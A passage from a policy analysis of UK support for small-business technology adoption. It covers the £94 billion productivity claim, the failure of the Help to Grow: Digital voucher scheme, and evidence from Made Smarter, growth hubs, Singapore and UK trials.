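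Only 5.9% of the firms used anything in that category, which could include both a factory robot and a program that sorts invoices. AI has also improved a lot since 2022, so the study may understate what a small firm could gain from it now.

Using more technologies did not reliably bring larger gains. Firms that used both cloud computing and business analytics had sales per worker about 17% lower than if the two separate gains had added up, which cancels out roughly the whole benefit of one of them. Liñares-Zegarra and Wilson suggest that the tools may overlap or be hard to combine. An owner choosing from the accelerator's 17 sets of offers might therefore do better to pick one or two that solve a known problem.

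Other research is more favourable to AI. Liñares-Zegarra and Wilson cite work by Brown and colleagues, who used earlier years of the same survey and found substantial productivity gains among SMEs that adopted AI, with the largest gains in service businesses and less productive firms. That would be good news for the accelerator's high-street businesses, but it is hard to tell from such comparisons whether the gains come from AI or from the type of firm that chooses to use it.

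### The £94 billion

The SME Digital Adoption Taskforce says in its report's executive summary that a 1% rise in SMEs' productivity could add £94 billion a year to the economy. But later in the report, it gives the rise as 1% "over 5 years" and credits the figure to Be the Business, a charity with a member on the taskforce.

The charity's own claim differed from both. Be the Business' *1% annual improvement in UK SME productivity would grow economy by £94bn* (2023) assumes productivity rises by 1% every year for five years. Be the Business' *Small changes for a big impact* adds that every SME employer, a group that excludes sole traders with no staff, would have to achieve this rise.

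Output that rises 1% a year is about 5.1% higher after five years, because each rise builds on the last. The £94 billion could be the extra output in the fifth year alone or the total over all five. Dividing it by the percentage gain in each case gives the annual output SMEs would need for that reading to be true.

| What the £94 billion could mean | Gain as a share of one year's output | SME output needed |
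|---|---|---|
| A single rise of 1% | 1% | £9.4 trillion |
| Five annual rises, extra output in the fifth year | 5.1% | £1.8 trillion |
| Five annual rises, extra output over all five years | 15.2% | £0.6 trillion |

The version in the taskforce's summary is impossible, because £9.4 trillion is about three times the size of the UK economy. An SME output of £1.8 trillion would be around 60% of the economy. That is the right order of magnitude but seems a little high, because SMEs provide about 60% of private-sector jobs and the economy also includes the public sector.

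The charity also said every small business would make an additional £65,000 in annual profit, which suggests that its £94 billion figure means extra output in a single year. Dividing £94 billion by £65,000 gives about 1.45 million, close to the number of UK SMEs with employees. The charity therefore seems to have divided the whole gain among these businesses and counted it all as profit, leaving nothing for higher wages, taxes or lower prices.

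Individual firms also differ widely from the average. A café that takes £3,000 a week has annual sales of £156,000. If it became 5.1% more productive and sold everything it could produce, its annual sales would rise by about £8,000, and its profit by less.

If £94 billion is the result of a 5.1% rise, a single 1% rise would be worth about £18 billion a year, a fifth of the figure in the taskforce's summary. The accelerator would contribute much less. If it helped between 20,000 and 99,999 employers of average size and each became 1% more productive, they would add roughly £250 million to £1.3 billion a year. The true figure would probably be lower, since many high-street firms are smaller than average and some that get help will have no employees.

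The £94 billion is the gain that would follow if productivity rose, whether because of technology, better management or better transport. None of this estimates what technology can do.

The Enterprise Research Centre's *Micro-business Britain* (2018) estimated that output would rise by £16.6 billion if micro-businesses doubled their use of the five technologies it linked to higher sales. This assumes that the technologies caused the higher sales. If better management explains half of the difference, the gain would be about half as large.

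The SME Digital Adoption Taskforce's interim report used an even larger figure from Sage, which sells some of the technology. Sage put the gain from untapped technology adoption at £232 billion, more than 7% of the UK economy. The interim report also said the Federation of Small Businesses had found that innovation raised small firms' revenues by 14.8%. The final report says only that innovative SMEs "recorded" this growth, without saying that innovation caused it.

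### From saved hours to higher profit

Even a reliable estimate of time saved would not show how much more a firm produces or earns, because that depends on what the owner does with the time.

A plumber with a waiting list who saves 2.5 hours of paperwork a week could spend that time on paid jobs and, at £40 an hour, bring in another £100 a week. A hairdresser with empty appointments has no extra customers to serve, so the same saving might add nothing to sales. The hairdresser could still go home earlier, which many owners would value more than money, but that benefit would not show up in profit or national output.

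If software saves each of a café's five employees half an hour a week, the owner gains financially only by cutting their paid hours or giving them other useful work. Half an hour spread across several shifts may be too little for either.

Many economic estimates leave out this step. Enterprise Nation and Dropbox valued the 150 hours in their survey at £3,400 per business leader, or about £23 an hour, and scaled this up to £8.1 billion for senior staff across the country. London Economics' *Adoption of Digital Financial Tools* describes a more detailed model that converts survey answers about time saved on routine financial tasks into economic output. It estimates that such tools have already brought savings and efficiency gains of £45.8 billion to £59.0 billion. Both approaches will overstate the extra output if owners spend much of the saved time resting.

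Small firms report saving time more often than saving money. According to an Enterprise Nation press release for a training day with OpenAI and Booking.com, 45% of SMEs named time saved as a benefit of AI, while 34% named fewer errors and 24% named lower operating costs. The respondents were probably keener on AI than most small firms, since only 30% of the hospitality and leisure businesses among them did not use AI at all.

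Enterprise Nation's May 2026 survey, which had a more representative sample, found that small firms use technology to work faster but rarely to do something new. This may limit the effect on sales. A restaurant that uses AI to write its weekly rota saves the manager some time. Using AI to answer calls during the dinner rush could win bookings the restaurant would otherwise have lost, which might raise profit even if it saved no time.

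The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade also asked about AI's effects on productivity and operating costs in its 2026 survey of businesses. The answers show what firms notice, but few small businesses measure output per hour, and none can observe what would have happened without the tool.

### Randomised trials

A randomised trial can separate the effect of a tool from the effect of good management. Researchers offer the tool to some businesses at random and compare them with the rest. With enough businesses, both groups should start with a similar mix of good and bad managers, so a later difference in profit is probably due to the tool.

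In an early trial in Kenya, Otis and colleagues gave some small business owners an AI mentor to message for advice and gave others a standard business guide. On average, the mentor made no difference to revenue or profit. Owners whose businesses had been doing well benefited, but those who had been struggling did worse. The mentor used GPT-4, which is far behind current models, and small businesses in Britain face different problems from those in Kenya. Even so, an average of zero can hide large gains and losses, and struggling owners may be the least able to tell good advice from bad.

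The UK government is running two trials of its own under a £316,981 research contract, the Department for Business and Trade's *Digital Adoption Trial 2* (2026). One will test ways to recruit small firms, and the other will test ways to advise them. A local authority will deliver both. The trials will address barriers such as a lack of urgency, fear of risk and limited knowledge, so they should help to show how to get more firms to adopt technology. To find out whether those firms also become more profitable, the researchers would need to follow their accounts for at least a year afterwards.

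## Why did so few firms use the previous software discount?

Help to Grow: Digital, the government's previous software discount scheme, had a target of 100,000 small firms, but only 830 redeemed a voucher. Few owners seem to have heard of it, the rules excluded most small businesses for the first six months, and some of the best-known software was missing.

### A target of 100,000 firms

Rishi Sunak, then chancellor, announced the scheme in the March 2021 Budget. In a speech quoted in Computing's *Why did 'Help to Grow Digital' fail?*, he promised to help "over a hundred thousand businesses" become more innovative, competitive and profitable.

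That September, a committee of MPs approved spending of up to £296 million over three years, according to *Help to Grow* (2021) in Hansard, the official record of Parliament. George Freeman, the minister presenting the scheme, said it could boost productivity by £7 billion. That is £70,000 for each of the 100,000 firms, a lot to expect from a voucher worth at most £5,000. Freeman also said each technology would raise productivity by a minimum of 7% to 18%, but the 2018 study behind those figures does not support calling them a minimum.

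Chi Onwurah, who spoke for Labour, backed the spending but warned that businesses already doing well would probably take up most of the support. She also complained that many market traders in Newcastle had too few employees to apply.

The voucher covered up to half the price of approved software for up to a year. To qualify, a business needed 5 to 249 employees and more than a year of trading. It also had to be a registered company or mutual, which ruled out sole traders even if they employed staff. A free website offered guides, a tool to help firms work out what they needed, and another to compare products.

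The Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy (BEIS), then the business department, opened the scheme on 20 January 2022. At first the vouchers covered only accounting and CRM software. BEIS added e-commerce software in July.

In December 2022, the government announced that applications would close on 2 February 2023. It said in its notice, *Final opportunity for businesses to access Help to Grow*, that too few firms were taking part to justify the continued cost to the taxpayer.

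### £19.8 million for 830 vouchers

BEIS received 1,507 applications and issued 1,377 vouchers, and firms redeemed 830 of them, according to RSM UK Consulting's *Evaluation of Help to Grow* (2023). A voucher counted as redeemed once the firm started using the product, even on a free trial, so fewer than 830 firms may have adopted software through the scheme.

The scheme closed after about a year instead of three and a half, so it is a little unfair to judge it against its full target of 100,000 firms. But at a steady pace, it would have needed more than 28,000 firms a year to reach that target, and 830 is only 3% of that.

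The final cost was £19.8 million, or about £23,900 for each redeemed voucher. Hollinrake (2024), then a business minister, gave the total in a letter to another MP, correcting an earlier estimate of £31.4 million.

Very little of the money reached small firms. Even if every voucher had been worth the full £5,000, at least 79% of the spending would have gone on other things. The average voucher was worth £992, so the true share was about 96%.

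| Type of software | Vouchers redeemed | Average value | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRM | 436 | £1,346 | About £587,000 |
| E-commerce | 203 | £1,112 | About £226,000 |
| Accounting | 191 | £58 | About £11,000 |
| All | 830 | £992 | £823,505 |

It is unclear how BEIS divided the other £19 million. A parliamentary question on Parallel Parliament asked how much BEIS had spent on setting up the scheme, running it and paying for vouchers, but the answer only promised data in spring 2023. Setting up and running the scheme included building a website and a voucher system, vetting suppliers and advertising.

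Much of that cost depended little on how many firms took part. A cost of £19 million works out at £190 each for 100,000 firms, but nearly £22,900 each for 830. The high cost per voucher is therefore mainly a result of low take-up, and doesn't show that BEIS overpaid for the website.

BEIS had budgeted £107 million for the following year, and nothing suggested that tens of thousands of firms were about to apply. This weakens the argument that the government closed the scheme too soon, even though it had already paid for the website and each extra voucher would have cost far less than £23,900.

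### How the evaluation worked

BEIS had hired RSM UK Consulting to follow the scheme until 2025 and compare participants with similar firms without a voucher. When the scheme closed early, the consultants dropped the comparison and concentrated on what had gone wrong.

The researchers surveyed applicants soon after they applied, getting 152 responses, and again at least three months later, getting 106. They also interviewed 19 firms that had redeemed a voucher, 11 that had shown interest but not applied, and 29 suppliers, advisers, officials and others. A separate online survey covered 1,003 owners and managers of small firms.

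These samples are good enough to identify common complaints but too small to show how much each one reduced take-up. The evaluation is especially weak on the 547 firms that received a voucher but never used it. The consultants asked 13 of them for an interview, and only one agreed.

### Too few owners knew about it

More than half of the suppliers interviewed blamed the marketing. BEIS advertised on radio, on social media and in print, but only 1% of the applicants surveyed said they had heard of the scheme from radio adverts. The most common source was a software supplier, at 27%, followed by marketing emails at 17%.

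Freeman had told MPs that the marketing budget was £7.5 million, with £1.5 million for the first year. If BEIS spent that £1.5 million, it paid about £1,000 for each application, slightly more than the average voucher was worth.

BEIS also made too little use of organisations that small firms already knew. Growth hubs, which give businesses local advice, told RSM UK Consulting that they had done little more than point firms to the website. The government was running Help to Grow: Management, a course for small businesses, at the same time, but most of the participants interviewed said nobody on the course had told them about the software vouchers.

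Better advertising might not have been enough. In an earlier trial of a digital support service, only 10% of firms in the treatment group reported using the service, according to the Behavioural Insights Team's *Be the Business Digital Evaluation*.

### Who could apply, and for what

Four months after the launch, Adam Harper of the Association of Accounting Technicians told MPs that the scheme's five-employee minimum excluded more than 90% of small businesses (Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2022).

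BEIS reduced the minimum to one employee that July, in an announcement titled *More than a million businesses now eligible for Help to Grow*. Firms with one to four employees redeemed 382 vouchers, 46% of the total, even though they had only about six months to apply and BEIS paused the scheme for part of that time. The original rule had clearly kept out some of the most interested firms. But about 1.2 million firms were eligible after the change, and fewer than one in 1,400 of them redeemed a voucher.

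The choice of software was also narrow. The website eventually listed 37 products from 16 suppliers, but several large companies were missing. Only three suppliers offered accounting software: Crunch, QuickBooks and Sage. Xero was not on the list. Harper pointed out that the tax authority listed more than 500 software companies as compatible with Making Tax Digital.

Part of the problem was how suppliers had to sell their software. Neil Ross of techUK told the committee that customers had to be able to add it to an online basket and pay for it there. Many companies sold business software through quotes or authorised resellers instead, and some decided changing this for one government scheme wasn't worth the effort. The committee's chair, Darren Jones, was surprised that Microsoft was not included.

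The voucher also paid only for the software. Tina McKenzie of the Federation of Small Businesses told MPs that most of the cost of a CRM system was in setting it up, and that she had never seen one for as little as £5,000. That may be true for larger firms, but a business with five users could get the cheapest version of Capsule, the most popular supplier in the scheme, for £720 a year. A business that size probably found it harder to make time to move its customer records into the new system than to pay for it.

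Firms that already had software often found the voucher hard to use. Many had bought a basic package during the pandemic and wanted a better version, but some had to open a new account with the same supplier to get the discount.

### Caution about fraud

BEIS designed the scheme just after the pandemic, when the government was facing heavy criticism over fraud in its Covid support programmes. Suppliers had to apply, show that their products met quality standards and pass technical tests. Some interviewees thought the checks received "disproportionate attention" and kept out good companies.

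RSM UK Consulting was more sympathetic, and concluded that looser rules would probably have attracted criticism too. This seems fair, since a £5,000 voucher is an obvious target for a fake supplier working with a fake customer. But the caution also slowed later improvements. Some suppliers said that some of the changes came too late to make much difference, and others complained that BEIS never acted on the feedback it had asked them for.

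techUK's *Closure of Help to Grow* blamed design flaws at launch and called for a tax incentive that would let firms choose their own software. techUK's members sell technology, so it would naturally prefer a subsidy with fewer restrictions. It did have some evidence that the design mattered, however, because a less restrictive Scottish grant had attracted more applications than it could fund.

There was probably some demand in the rest of the UK too. In the online survey, three quarters of owners and managers said they were willing to adopt new technology. Of those, 45% said the software they needed was too expensive and 38% didn't know which to choose. The respondents came from an online database, so they were probably more comfortable with technology than most people who run small firms.

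### The firms that did take part

BEIS wanted to reach owners who knew little about digital technology, but many participants already knew what they wanted. Fifteen of the 17 discount users who discussed their reasons had come for a specific product or type of software. Only about a third of the applicants surveyed had used the website's learning materials.

Construction firms make up 14% of SMEs but redeemed 5% of the vouchers, while information and communication firms redeemed 15%. The results group hospitality under "other sectors", which had 81 vouchers in total, so very few cafés and hotels can have taken part. That is a poor precedent for the accelerator, which emphasises the high street.

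### Did the vouchers help?

Firms that used the vouchers were mostly pleased with them. In the later survey, 75% of respondents said they would not have bought the software without the voucher, and 60% reported saving time. About a third thought the software had increased their sales, but only 10% reported lower unit costs.

The 75% figure measures additionality, the part of an outcome that would not have happened without the support. If it is right, about 620 of the 830 purchases were additional, at a cost to the government of nearly £32,000 each. In interviews, however, 6 of 17 businesses that had used the discount said they would have bought the software anyway. If that share applied to all purchases, the cost would rise to about £37,000 per additional purchase.

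Both survey results are uncertain because only 9% of the firms contacted responded. The question about benefits had 84 respondents, so the 60% who reported saving time were about 50 firms. If nobody else saved time, the true share among all 830 redeemers would be 6%, and if everyone else did, it would be 96%. The true share is almost certainly somewhere in between, but there is no good way to tell where, because either owners who liked their software or those with a complaint may have been more willing to answer.

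Some problems would have remained even with a higher response rate. Owners can only guess what they would have done without a voucher, and some may have answered favourably out of politeness because the scheme had just saved them £1,000. Others would have bought the same software later, so the voucher only brought their purchase forward.

### How the accelerator differs

| Feature | Help to Grow: Digital | The accelerator |
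|---|---|---|
| Who pays for discounts | The government | Apparently the companies |
| Who chooses the products | BEIS, from suppliers' applications | The companies; how the government chose them is unclear |
| Who can take part | At first, registered firms with 5 to 249 employees; later 1 to 249 | Each company sets its own rules |
| How to get a discount | Apply for a voucher, then redeem it within 30 days | Follow the company's own process |
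| Range | CRM, accounting and e-commerce software | Accounting software, broadband, card payments, AI tools and training |
| Promotion | National campaign, with a planned budget of £7.5 million | Festival, government web page and publicity campaign |
| Length of discount | Up to 12 months | 6 to 12 months for accounting software |
| Evaluation | Independent, but cut short | No published plan |

The accelerator's main advantage is that failure would cost the taxpayer much less. If only 830 firms use it, the result will be embarrassing but fairly cheap, because the government has not built a voucher system and doesn't have to reimburse suppliers. The *Help to Grow* guidance for vendors explained that, under the old scheme, suppliers gave the discount first and then claimed the money back.

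The new partnership also avoids the worst of the previous discount's eligibility rules. Sole traders can use several of the offers, and suppliers can sell as they usually do. This may be one reason Xero and Microsoft are taking part this time.

Removing the voucher application may not make much difference to uptake, because applying was one of the best parts of the old scheme. One interviewee said firms could apply and learn whether they were eligible in the time it took to make a cup of coffee. In the later survey, 94% of respondents found their voucher easy to redeem.

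The accelerator offers more personal help from the start than the previous scheme did. BEIS had planned one-to-one advice, and *Help to Grow* (2022) set out terms for a pilot, but BEIS closed the scheme before ordinary applicants could use the advice. The accelerator includes onboarding from Intuit and Xero, and the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade says Xero's offer includes 24-hour support. That should help with the set-up problem McKenzie described.

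The discounts on accounting software are larger too. A new customer on Xero's Grow plan would save about £222 in the first year, nearly four times the average accounting voucher.

### Which faults could return?

Low awareness is still the biggest risk. It makes sense for suppliers to promote the offers, because applicants most often heard about the old scheme from them. But suppliers can most easily contact their existing customers, who already use some technology and may not qualify for discounts meant for new customers. RSM UK Consulting recommended working with growth hubs and other local organisations from the start, and the accelerator's only clear steps towards this are a few events run with business groups. The consultants also recommended a single website for all business support, and the government is now closer to providing one.

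The accelerator's range is wider overall than the old scheme's, but none of its known offers is a discount on CRM or e-commerce software, which accounted for 77% of the redeemed vouchers. A small furniture maker that wants to keep track of customers or open an online shop might have found more useful software in the old scheme.

A few voucher users also said that paying full price when the discount ended after a year would put them under financial pressure, and some wanted an automatic email to warn them. The accelerator's suppliers could easily send one, but they would probably lose some customers by doing so.

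### Which checks has the government given up?

BEIS assessed each product before listing it. The *Help to Grow* application guidance required suppliers to declare that their software met recognised cyber security standards, and the vendor terms were a legally binding contract. The department has not announced equivalent checks for the accelerator.

This matters less than it might seem, because the fraud checks protected public money and the accelerator puts little of it at risk. The cyber security check relied on suppliers' own declarations, and large companies such as Microsoft and Sage would lose more from a security failure than from being removed from a government web page.

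The comparison tool may be a greater loss. Of the few dozen applicants who rated it, 73% were satisfied, although some suppliers thought it compared products that were too different. A similar tool could help an owner choosing between Xero, QuickBooks and Sage now, especially if it showed the price after the discount ends.

The old scheme also left a public record because BEIS issued the vouchers itself and knew how many firms applied, what they bought and how much each one saved. Most of what is known about the scheme's failure comes from those records and the evaluation. The SME Digital Adoption Taskforce wanted "careful evaluations" to guide new support. The department could start by asking each partner company how many small businesses sign up and how many are still paying a year later. This would cost very little if the department asked before the first discounts end in June.

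## What support gets small firms to adopt technology?

Small firms seem to adopt more technology when they get practical help as well as money. The OECD's *Suggested policy measures for the United Kingdom* makes the fullest case for this in the UK. It contains 15 proposals, which the OECD discussed with national and regional bodies in October 2025. But the evidence is uneven, because it is unclear how most support programmes' clients would have done without that help.

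### Money plus advice

A discount lowers the price, but a firm still has to choose the right product, move its records across and persuade staff to use it. The OECD therefore thinks financial support works better alongside training and advice. It cites a study by Liu, Cowling and Zhang, who found that UK tax credits for research and development had the most effect on innovation when firms also took outside advice. This is only indirect evidence about businesses such as cafés and hairdressers, since just 2.4% of SMEs used those credits.

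Companies that sell software seem to accept that adoption takes more than acquiring technology. *How the UK can become an AI Adoption Superpower*, a collection of essays published by the British Chambers of Commerce, has contributors from Google, Microsoft, Intuit, Xero and Barclays. According to its introduction, the essays share an argument that adoption also depends on leadership, skills and trust.

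The accelerator offers both discounts and training, but a firm can easily take one without the other. Intuit, Sage and Xero combine the two. However, their help is mainly with their own products, so it does little for an owner who hasn't yet decided which product to buy.

### Made Smarter

Made Smarter, a government programme for small manufacturers, is the best-known UK example of combined support. Gloucestershire County Council's *£800k available to support SW manufacturers for digital adoption* lists the support available to manufacturers in the South West: one-to-one advice, management training, an undergraduate intern for up to 250 hours, and a grant of up to £20,000 for equipment or software, which the firm must match with its own money. Business Biscuit's *Funding boost for West's SME manufacturers* reports that 49 firms in the West of England had received £675,000, an average of about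 £13,800 each.

The OECD cites evaluations in which firms became more confident, adopted digital tools faster and had some early productivity gains, particularly when they got both advice and matched funding. These results are encouraging, but a firm that spends £13,800 of its own money is already fairly sure it wants the technology, and some of these firms would probably have bought it anyway, perhaps a year or two later.

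Many of the programme's published figures only measure activity. In Yorkshire, it has engaged more than 1,250 manufacturers since 2021 and produced over 715 "digital roadmaps", according to Bradford Means Business' *West Yorkshire manufacturers get £2.4m digital transformation boost*. These roadmaps are plans, and firms may not have carried out some of them.

The government has budgeted £99 million to give this kind of help to around 5,500 firms in England, or about £18,000 each. At that rate, helping 20,000 firms, the smallest number that fits the accelerator's promise, would cost £360 million. A factory that wants sensors on its machines may well need an £18,000 package, but that is more than a café needs for bookkeeping software. The programme covers only manufacturers and, more recently, professional and business services, so cafés are not eligible.

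### Growth hubs

Growth hubs are open to a much wider range of businesses. England has about 40, which advise small firms on subjects such as planning, finance and recruitment. A 2022 Technopolis evaluation, cited by the OECD, found that the hubs had engaged around 8% of all businesses in England, against a target of 2.5%. By comparison, the accelerator's promise covers at most 1.8% of the UK's SMEs.

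Firms that used a hub employed 14% more people than non-users one year after first contact, and 22% more after five years. Self-selection could explain part of the difference, because firms that ask for help may differ from those that don't.

Suppose a roofer wins a contract with a housing association and asks a hub for advice on hiring, while another roofer is happy working alone and never calls. If the first has two employees a year later, someone simply comparing the two firms would credit the hub with both jobs. Evaluators can reduce this problem by comparing firms of similar size in the same industry, but they can't easily observe a new contract or an owner's ambition.

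The timing makes self-selection look likely. Most of the gap appeared in the first year, and the hub users' lead grew by only about another 7% over the next four years, as we'd expect if firms tend to contact a hub when they are about to expand. But good advice can also work quickly, for instance by helping a firm get a loan, so the hubs probably caused some of the gap.

Digital support was a small part of the hubs' work, so even if they caused all the growth, we could conclude little about technology from it. The OECD proposes that hubs give more digital support, by helping owners with simple matters such as choosing software or improving a website and referring firms with harder problems to specialists. A hub adviser could also tell the café owner which of the 17 companies' offers aren't useful to the business.

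It may be difficult to get owners to take advice, even from someone they know. The Behavioural Insights Team evaluated an online software guide that small firms received alongside support from relationship managers, the Lloyds bank staff who look after business customers. The team planned a randomised trial but had trouble recruiting firms and had to use weaker comparisons instead. Lloyds is also one of the accelerator's partners and may have similar trouble interesting its customers in the offers.

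### Learning from other owners

The OECD heard strong support for peer learning, where owners learn from others who have faced the same problem. It proposes groups of 8 to 15 firms that would meet for two to three years. Each group would have a trained facilitator and ban sales pitches. Members would agree on targets, visit each other's premises and compare progress. Large companies could host visits or give examples but would not be core members.

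Evolve Digital, a UK programme, tested a shorter form of support in a randomised trial. It brought small family firms together in online groups to learn about digital technology, and was meant to address a lack of information about what the tools do and why they might be useful (Bennett School, 2023). The Enterprise Research Centre's *Evaluation of the Evolve Digital programme* (2022) found a sizeable positive effect compared with the control group. Because firms were assigned at random, this is better evidence than the growth hubs' employment figures. It is less clear whether the programme would work as well for businesses that aren't family firms, or for owners who would never apply to join a trial.

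Germany's energy-efficiency networks bring companies together to cut their energy use. Members made substantial, verifiable savings, but less advanced firms hesitated to join until they saw results from others, and recruiting new members has remained difficult.

The accelerator's events will bring some owners together, but mostly for a single session, often run by a supplier. Long-term groups would be hard to provide on the same scale. Reaching 20,000 firms in groups of 8 to 15 would take about 1,300 to 2,500 groups, each with its own facilitator. A few hundred groups for the least confident firms might be more realistic.

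Management training could help too. The OECD cites official 2023 figures in which 37% of the best-managed tenth of firms had tested or adopted AI, compared with 3% of the worst-managed tenth. Help to Grow: Management, the government's 12-week course, combines teaching with mentoring and peer learning, and 91% of participants said they were likely to recommend it. The OECD suggests a new version for firms with a specific technology project. Each firm would finish with at least one digital process in daily use, which would be a better measure of the course's success than whether participants would recommend it.

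### Vouchers in two stages

The OECD still recommends vouchers, despite the failure of Help to Grow: Digital. A firm would first get a small voucher to find out what it needs, then a larger one if it completes that stage. Growth hubs, libraries' business centres or chambers of commerce could hand out the vouchers and give light advice. Firms would spend the vouchers with approved suppliers.

Paying for a diagnosis before paying for software could save a lot of money. If 1,000 firms each received £500 for a diagnosis, and 400 of them went on to receive £4,500 for software and set-up, the vouchers would cost £2.3 million in total. Giving all 1,000 firms £5,000 at the outset could cost £5 million. The other 600 firms might also learn from the diagnosis that they don't need the software.

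A similar Swiss scheme for innovation projects gives a small firm a voucher worth 15,000 Swiss francs (about £14,000) to study whether an idea is feasible. Firms continue with 77% of the ideas afterwards, and 26% of the ideas progress to a full project under the national innovation agency. These figures don't show how many of the ideas would have gone ahead without the voucher.

Each extra stage gives a busy owner another chance to give up. Under Help to Grow: Digital, which had only one stage, 40% of the firms that received a voucher never used it.

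The accelerator works in the opposite order. A firm gets its biggest discount at the start, whether or not anyone has checked that the product suits it, and pays full price later. This is simpler and costs the government almost nothing, but the owner has to work out what the firm needs.

### A first AI project

For firms with little experience of AI, the OECD proposes a package that would get one tool into regular use within 8 to 12 weeks. It would start with a short session in which an accredited coach helps the owner pick one process to improve, preferably one where AI could save time or reduce errors. They would write a brief plan covering the data the tool needs, who is responsible, what could go wrong and how to tell whether the tool is working.

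A voucher would then pay for practical work, such as preparing data, connecting the tool to the firm's other software and training staff. The government would release the money as the firm reached agreed milestones. A small wholesaler, for example, might use the package to turn emailed orders into entries in its stock system. It would get its first payment when the plan was approved and the rest once the tool was processing real orders.

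Many first uses of AI now take far less than 12 weeks. An owner can start drafting emails with a chatbot in an afternoon, and a voucher for that would waste public money. But a mistake in the wholesaler's project could send a customer 500 boxes instead of 50, so somebody has to test it and decide which orders a person should still check.

The proposal also addresses the worry about data better than the accelerator does. Firms would keep ownership of their data, and a supplier could not use it to train AI or for other commercial purposes unless the firm chose to grant a separate licence. Firms could also switch supplier without penalty. The accelerator's published offers contain no common promise of this kind.

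Dell's offer has the most similar structure, with a workshop, a 30-day trial and a follow-up workshop. Microsoft's coaching and 30-day plan resemble the OECD's first step. Neither company says it will pay for the work in the middle, where a small firm without IT staff is most likely to get stuck.

### Independent advisers

The OECD wants Made Smarter to use a larger pool of consultants, with strict independence standards and regular reviews of their quality. It thinks this would reduce the risk of lock-in and make firms trust the programme more. It also proposes a public catalogue of approved products, with side-by-side comparisons and access to an independent adviser.

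Independent advisers can be biased too. The OECD notes that experienced consultants tend to favour technologies they already know, much as an accountant may recommend the software the practice uses. But a consultant who prefers Sage out of habit can still be persuaded to recommend Xero, whereas Sage's own staff presumably can't.

Among the accelerator's partners, Barclays and Visa don't sell accounting software, so their advisers could in principle compare products fairly. Lloyds doesn't either, but it has a joint offer with Xero. None of them has promised supplier-neutral advice, and the government could ask for such a promise at no cost.

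### Singapore's results

Singapore's SMEs Go Digital is one of the few foreign programmes with a measured effect on firms' results. It supported more than 88,000 SMEs between 2017 and 2024, equivalent to nearly 30% of the country's total in 2024. Its Start Digital scheme gives new or undigitised firms basic tools such as accounting software and online payments. The separate Productivity Solutions Grant subsidises more advanced products from an approved list.

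The OECD gives the main results of an evaluation by Singapore's Ministry of Trade and Industry, which covered 2017 to 2020.

| Average effect | Productivity Solutions Grant | Start Digital |
|---|---|---|
| Value added per worker | 3% higher | 1.8% higher |
| Revenue | 2.2% higher | 1.6% higher |
| Productivity of micro firms | Up to 6.4% higher | Up to 4.4% higher |

These gains are much smaller than the 7% to 18% that British ministers have quoted for each technology, which is part of the reason they are more believable. They could still be worth having. For a café with annual sales of £156,000, a 2.2% increase is about £3,400 a year. That is several times the full price of most accounting plans in the accelerator, although only part of the extra revenue would be profit.

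The figures may not transfer well to Britain. The last year of the evaluation included the start of the pandemic, when a shop that could sell online had an unusual advantage. Firms also had to apply for the grants, so self-selection could have affected the results. The OECD doesn't give the programme's cost, so it's impossible to say from these results whether Singapore got good value.

Products for a particular industry were almost twice as effective as general ones at improving productivity and revenue, a finding especially relevant to the high street. Most of the accelerator's products are general, and only Planday's rota software is clearly aimed at hospitality firms.

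Singapore also runs an advice service, Chief Technology Officer-as-a-Service, like the one the SME Digital Adoption Taskforce wanted for the UK. Owners answer a few questions online and get suggestions for suitable products and grants. A firm that needs more help can talk to a government-approved consultant, and the first round of advice is free. With more than 450 subsidised products to choose from, firms probably need some guidance.

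### Two trials in England

The UK government tested business support through its Business Basics programme, which funded 32 projects with more than 3,500 SMEs between 2018 and 2022. BEIS reports that 17 of the projects were designed as randomised trials. The 32 projects averaged about 110 firms each, which is often too few to detect a modest effect.

Two more trials are now under way. Tech Adoption for Growth covers the West of England, the rest of Gloucestershire, Swindon and Wiltshire. Firms get either four workshops or regular one-to-one support from a consultant, according to the West of England Combined Authority's *Free digital and technology support to help your business grow*. Williams (2026) explains in *How your business could gain* that the programme assigns firms to one or the other at random. UMi's *Making digital tools accessible for West Yorkshire businesses* describes a similar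 pilot in West Yorkshire, the Digital Knowledge Exchange. Every firm gets the main four-month programme, and some are randomly chosen for additional support.

| | Tech Adoption for Growth | Digital Knowledge Exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Who can join | Sole traders and SMEs | SMEs in any sector |
| What the trial compares | A consultant or workshops | The main programme with or without extra support |
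| Topics | AI, cyber security, marketing, online sales, accounting and other business software | AI, cyber security, marketing, CRM and cloud software |
| Firms by May 2026 | Almost 200 | More than 650 |
| Results by 5 December 2026 | None published | None published |

Tech Adoption for Growth appears to be the Department for Business and Trade's second recruitment and advice trial. The department gave Verian, a research company, a £316,981 research contract for the second trial, running to 7 May 2027, and Business West's *Privacy Notice for Tech Adoption for Growth Pilot Project* names Verian as the evaluator. Verian also has a £300,499 contract for an earlier trial with the same aims, which the Department for Business and Trade (2025) listed as ending in August 2027. The earlier trial is probably the one in West Yorkshire.

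The contracts also cover the trials of ways to recruit owners. The results could help the department promote the accelerator, especially to owners who see no urgent reason to change.

If workshops are nearly as effective as support from a consultant, the government could help far more firms for the same money. An earlier programme in the West of England gave 115 firms in-depth support from a consultant, while almost 500 attended 17 workshops (Batten, 2026, *Free digital tech advice programme now available to South West businesses*). So far, the public evidence consists mostly of testimonials. A Bristol bakery that took part in the earlier programme reported 15% more Instagram followers and three leads for wholesale customers, but the effect on its sales is unclear.

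### What the trials can't show

Neither programme's public description mentions a comparison group that gets no help. If firms with a consultant and firms in workshops adopted the same amount of technology, it would be unclear whether both kinds of support had worked or neither had. The West Yorkshire trial can show whether the extra support is worthwhile, but without such a group it could not show whether the main programme works.

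The number of firms also limits what the researchers can learn. Suppose 50 out of 100 firms with a consultant adopt a new tool, compared with 40 out of 100 in workshops. The margin of error on that 10-point difference is about 14 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. With 650 firms split evenly between the two groups, the margin would be about eight points, which would make the same difference much more convincing. The West of England programme still had many spaces in May, so its final sample may be larger.

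Random assignment also doesn't make the participants typical of small firms. One of the owners Williams quotes runs a consultancy that advises small businesses on AI, so she was unlikely to have been reluctant to adopt the technology. Firms can also opt out of the evaluation, which could skew the results if those that found the support useless are more likely to opt out.

Tech Adoption for Growth is fairly cheap compared with Made Smarter. Business Biscuit reports that the department provided £1 million for it, which is about £5,000 for each of the first 200 firms and less per firm as more join. The £5,000 is still over 20 times what a firm on Xero's Grow plan saves through the accelerator.

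### The 2027/28 pilot

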